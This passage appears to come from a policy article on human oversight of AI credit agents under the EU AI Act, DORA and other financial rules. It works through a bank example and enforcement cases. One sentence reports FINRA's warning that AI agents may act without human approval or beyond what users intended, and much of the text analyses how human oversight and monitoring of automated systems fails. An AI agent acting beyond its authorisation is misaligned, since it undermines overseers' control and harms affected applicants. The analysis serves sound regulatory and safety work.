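A provider could close part of this gap in its instructions, which deployers must follow. They could specify, for example, that officers need at least eight minutes for each decision they review and must assess 20 applications a month without the agent. But a provider that does this makes its product look more expensive than a competitor's. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the uneven way the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. The provider has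 to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of the bias, but the deployer largely controls the conditions that encourage it, such as daily quotas.

National law or a collective agreement could also set a minimum standard. The Act allows member states to adopt rules on AI at work that are more favourable to workers, and to encourage collective agreements that are too. A bank's union could therefore try to negotiate a limit on how many decisions each officer has to oversee. The Australian union that challenged Commonwealth Bank's job cuts could argue about call volumes only after the bank had announced the cuts.

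Even without a number, a regulator could test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how difficult this is. A checklist is cheap but may miss overseers who have the right job title and catch nothing. Experiments with real overseers are more informative, but they are expensive and have to fit each workplace. A regulator with limited staff will probably start with the checklist. The non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers something in between. Its awareness measures include one called "forced error", apparently related to the planted errors that researchers use. The guide dates from before the Omnibus, and the agency plans to update it.

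### Green's objection that oversight rules give false comfort

Testing matters because a rule that only puts a person in place could do harm. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argued this after reviewing 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms in government. It found two flaws. People are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they over-rely on the algorithm, override it in the wrong cases or introduce their own biases. The policies also assume that oversight works, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and suppliers to avoid blame when harm results.

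The bank's risk committee might doubt that the agent is accurate enough, but approve it because a manager says 36 experienced officers oversee it. If the officers in fact catch one error in twenty, they have not made the decisions much safer, even though the committee dropped its objection because of them. When an applicant complains, the bank can also point to the officer who missed the mistake.

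Green proposes putting the burden of proof on government agencies that want to use algorithms. An agency would first have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide empirical evidence that any oversight it promises works. The plan would then need public review and approval. A private bank has no comparable public vote. Its closest equivalent is the impact assessment it sends to the authority, which describes the planned oversight but need not prove that it works.

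The AI Act itself has drawn similar criticism. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that the law relies on human oversight without evidence that such oversight reduces risk. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an interviewee, Walter, says too many people treat oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person looks over it.

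There are good replies to this problem, though none of them solves it. The Act requires human oversight in addition to other safeguards, not in place of them. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, control the quality of their data, and meet requirements on accuracy and security, and oversight is for the risks that remain. The Commission also takes the position that a human signature does not change a system's classification, so a company can't avoid the high-risk rules simply by having a person sign off on the system's output.

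Gaube and colleagues share much of Green's concern. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. They therefore define oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. Under that definition, the bank's 36 officers would count as effective overseers only if applicants were better off with them. The Act uses the word "effectively" but doesn't define it this way, so the definition would apply only if regulators or courts adopted it.

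Green's evidence also mostly concerns people who judge individual cases with an algorithm's advice, so his argument is weaker against giving people the power to stop a system. An officer who misses most wrong refusals when reviewing cases individually may still suspend the agent when complaints triple in a week, and somebody must be able to do that. The Spanish guide says that human involvement in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. A bank that accepted Green's argument might have its officers review fewer individual decisions and spend the time examining samples, complaints and trends.

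### Rechecking 25,500 decisions

The law that obliges the bank to suspend a faulty agent doesn't oblige it to have enough staff to repair the damage. Suppose a software update makes the agent misread the income of self-employed applicants, and an officer notices after three days. The agent has made 25,500 decisions in that time. The 36 officers can handle 1,800 cases a day but already have 1,500 of their own, so they can recheck 300 a day:

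$$\text{working days} = \frac{3 \times 8{,}500}{36 \times 50 - 1{,}500} = \frac{25{,}500}{300} = 85$$

That is about four months. By then, some people who should have got a loan will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and others will have started to miss payments on loans they should not have received.

The calculation also assumes that the agent is running again on the fourth day. While it is off, the backlog of new applications grows by 8,200 a day even if the officers recheck nothing.

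Small changes affect the result greatly because the officers can recheck cases only in their spare time, which is a sixth of their day. If they are slightly out of practice and each decide 45 cases a day instead of 50, together they have time to recheck only 120 a day, and the job takes 212 working days. At 50 cases a day, 60 officers instead of 36 would finish in 17 days. At €60,000 a year each, the extra 24 officers would cost €1.44 million a year, a small part of the €9.84 million the bank saved by cutting 164. If the bank found the fault after one day, 36 officers deciding 50 cases a day could finish in about 28 days.

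The bank could avoid much of this work by repairing the agent and having it decide all 25,500 cases again. If the repaired agent reached a different decision in 10% of them, the officers would have 2,550 cases to check, which would take eight and a half days. A sensible bank would try this first. But it works only if the repair is right, and the same 36 officers have to judge that. They should at least check a random sample of the unchanged decisions, because a second fault could have affected those.

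EU data protection law already lets people demand that a person review a significant decision that a computer made alone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. If 5% of the people in the example asked for a review, the bank would have 1,275 requests, enough to fill more than four days of the officers' spare time, and it couldn't leave those cases until last.

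### What financial regulators require when a system fails

Financial regulation comes closer to covering the step the AI Act leaves out. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to plan how to continue critical or important functions if their computer systems fail, to test those plans at least once a year, and to be able to leave a technology supplier without disrupting the business. Senior management has final responsibility.

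If the bank plans for officers to process applications by hand, a realistic yearly test would show that they can do 18% of the work, but only if people decide applications during the test. Switching to a backup server and confirming that the agent runs there would not show what staff can do. DORA's drafters also had mainly outages and cyberattacks in mind. If the agent keeps running but wrongly refuses applicants, the bank's continuity plan may not start until somebody notices.

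In the UK, banks and other large financial firms must identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the greatest disruption that customers and markets could tolerate. Since March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. They must also map the resources each service depends on, including people as well as technology, which gives supervisors a direct reason to ask about staffing. If a bank sets a limit of two days for decisions on emergency loans, it has to explain how 36 officers would meet it.

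However, the firm itself decides which services are important and sets the limit, though the regulators can challenge its choices. Payments and access to deposits clearly qualify as important. New credit cards may not, since a customer can usually wait or apply elsewhere. If they don't, the bank would need no impact tolerance for its agent's work.

US brokers must supervise their business whether or not they use AI agents. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warns in its 2026 annual regulatory oversight report that agents may act without human approval or beyond what the user intended, and that their many steps can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where a person should be involved, monitor what agents can access, and keep track of their actions. These suggestions are about applying existing rules and do not add a staffing requirement.

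Singapore's government published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026 that deals more directly with lost skills. It notes that agents may take over the simple tasks from which new employees learn, and recommends that companies identify the core abilities each job requires and give staff enough training and practical work to keep them. A bank following this advice would have its junior officers decide some loan applications without the agent. This is similar to the practice requirement for reactor operators, but the framework does not specify how much practice staff need. The framework is also voluntary, so a bank faces no fine for ignoring it. The EU's law is binding, but its literacy rule covers knowledge of AI, not the ability to assess a loan.

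### Penalties for weak oversight of automated systems

The Article 26 duty to oversee a credit agent does not start until December 2027, so no authority can have fined a bank for breaching it. But regulators and courts have already dealt with companies whose staff could not oversee older software. Although those cases did not involve the kind of AI agent the bank uses, the failures were similar.

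In August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on all but one of its servers. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, the firm's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error before trading opened, and nobody acted on them. When the faulty server began to flood the market with orders, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the servers where it worked, which made things worse. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the SEC fined it $12 million. The SEC found, among other failings, that Knight lacked adequate procedures to guide its staff during such an incident. A bank deciding how many competent people to keep should probably worry more about losses like Knight's than about penalties.

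A warning achieves little if people can click it away, as happened at Citigroup's London trading arm in May 2022. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The system blocked part of the order and displayed a pop-up window with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of them visible, which the trader dismissed. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order. In 2024 UK regulators fined the firm about £62 million and criticised how slowly its monitoring staff escalated alerts.

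Courts have also refused to treat a decision as human when a person barely takes part in it. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled on the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform after software flagged them for fraud. Uber argued that its employees had made the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and applied the data protection rules on automated decisions. The bank would risk the same result if its officers approved the agent's refusals in a few seconds each.

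The clearest case of understaffing concerns US Bank, one of the largest American banks. Its software searched customers' transactions for signs of money laundering and produced alerts for investigators to examine. US authorities found that for years the bank had limited the number of alerts based on how many investigators it had, rather than on the risk. Its own staff had sampled transactions below the cut-off for alerts and found many that the bank should have reported. Instead of hiring more investigators, the bank stopped the sampling. In 2018 it agreed to pay more than $600 million in penalties, which also covered other failings. A supervisor who asks a bank for the results of its planted-error tests should therefore also ask when it last ran one and, if it has stopped, who made that decision.
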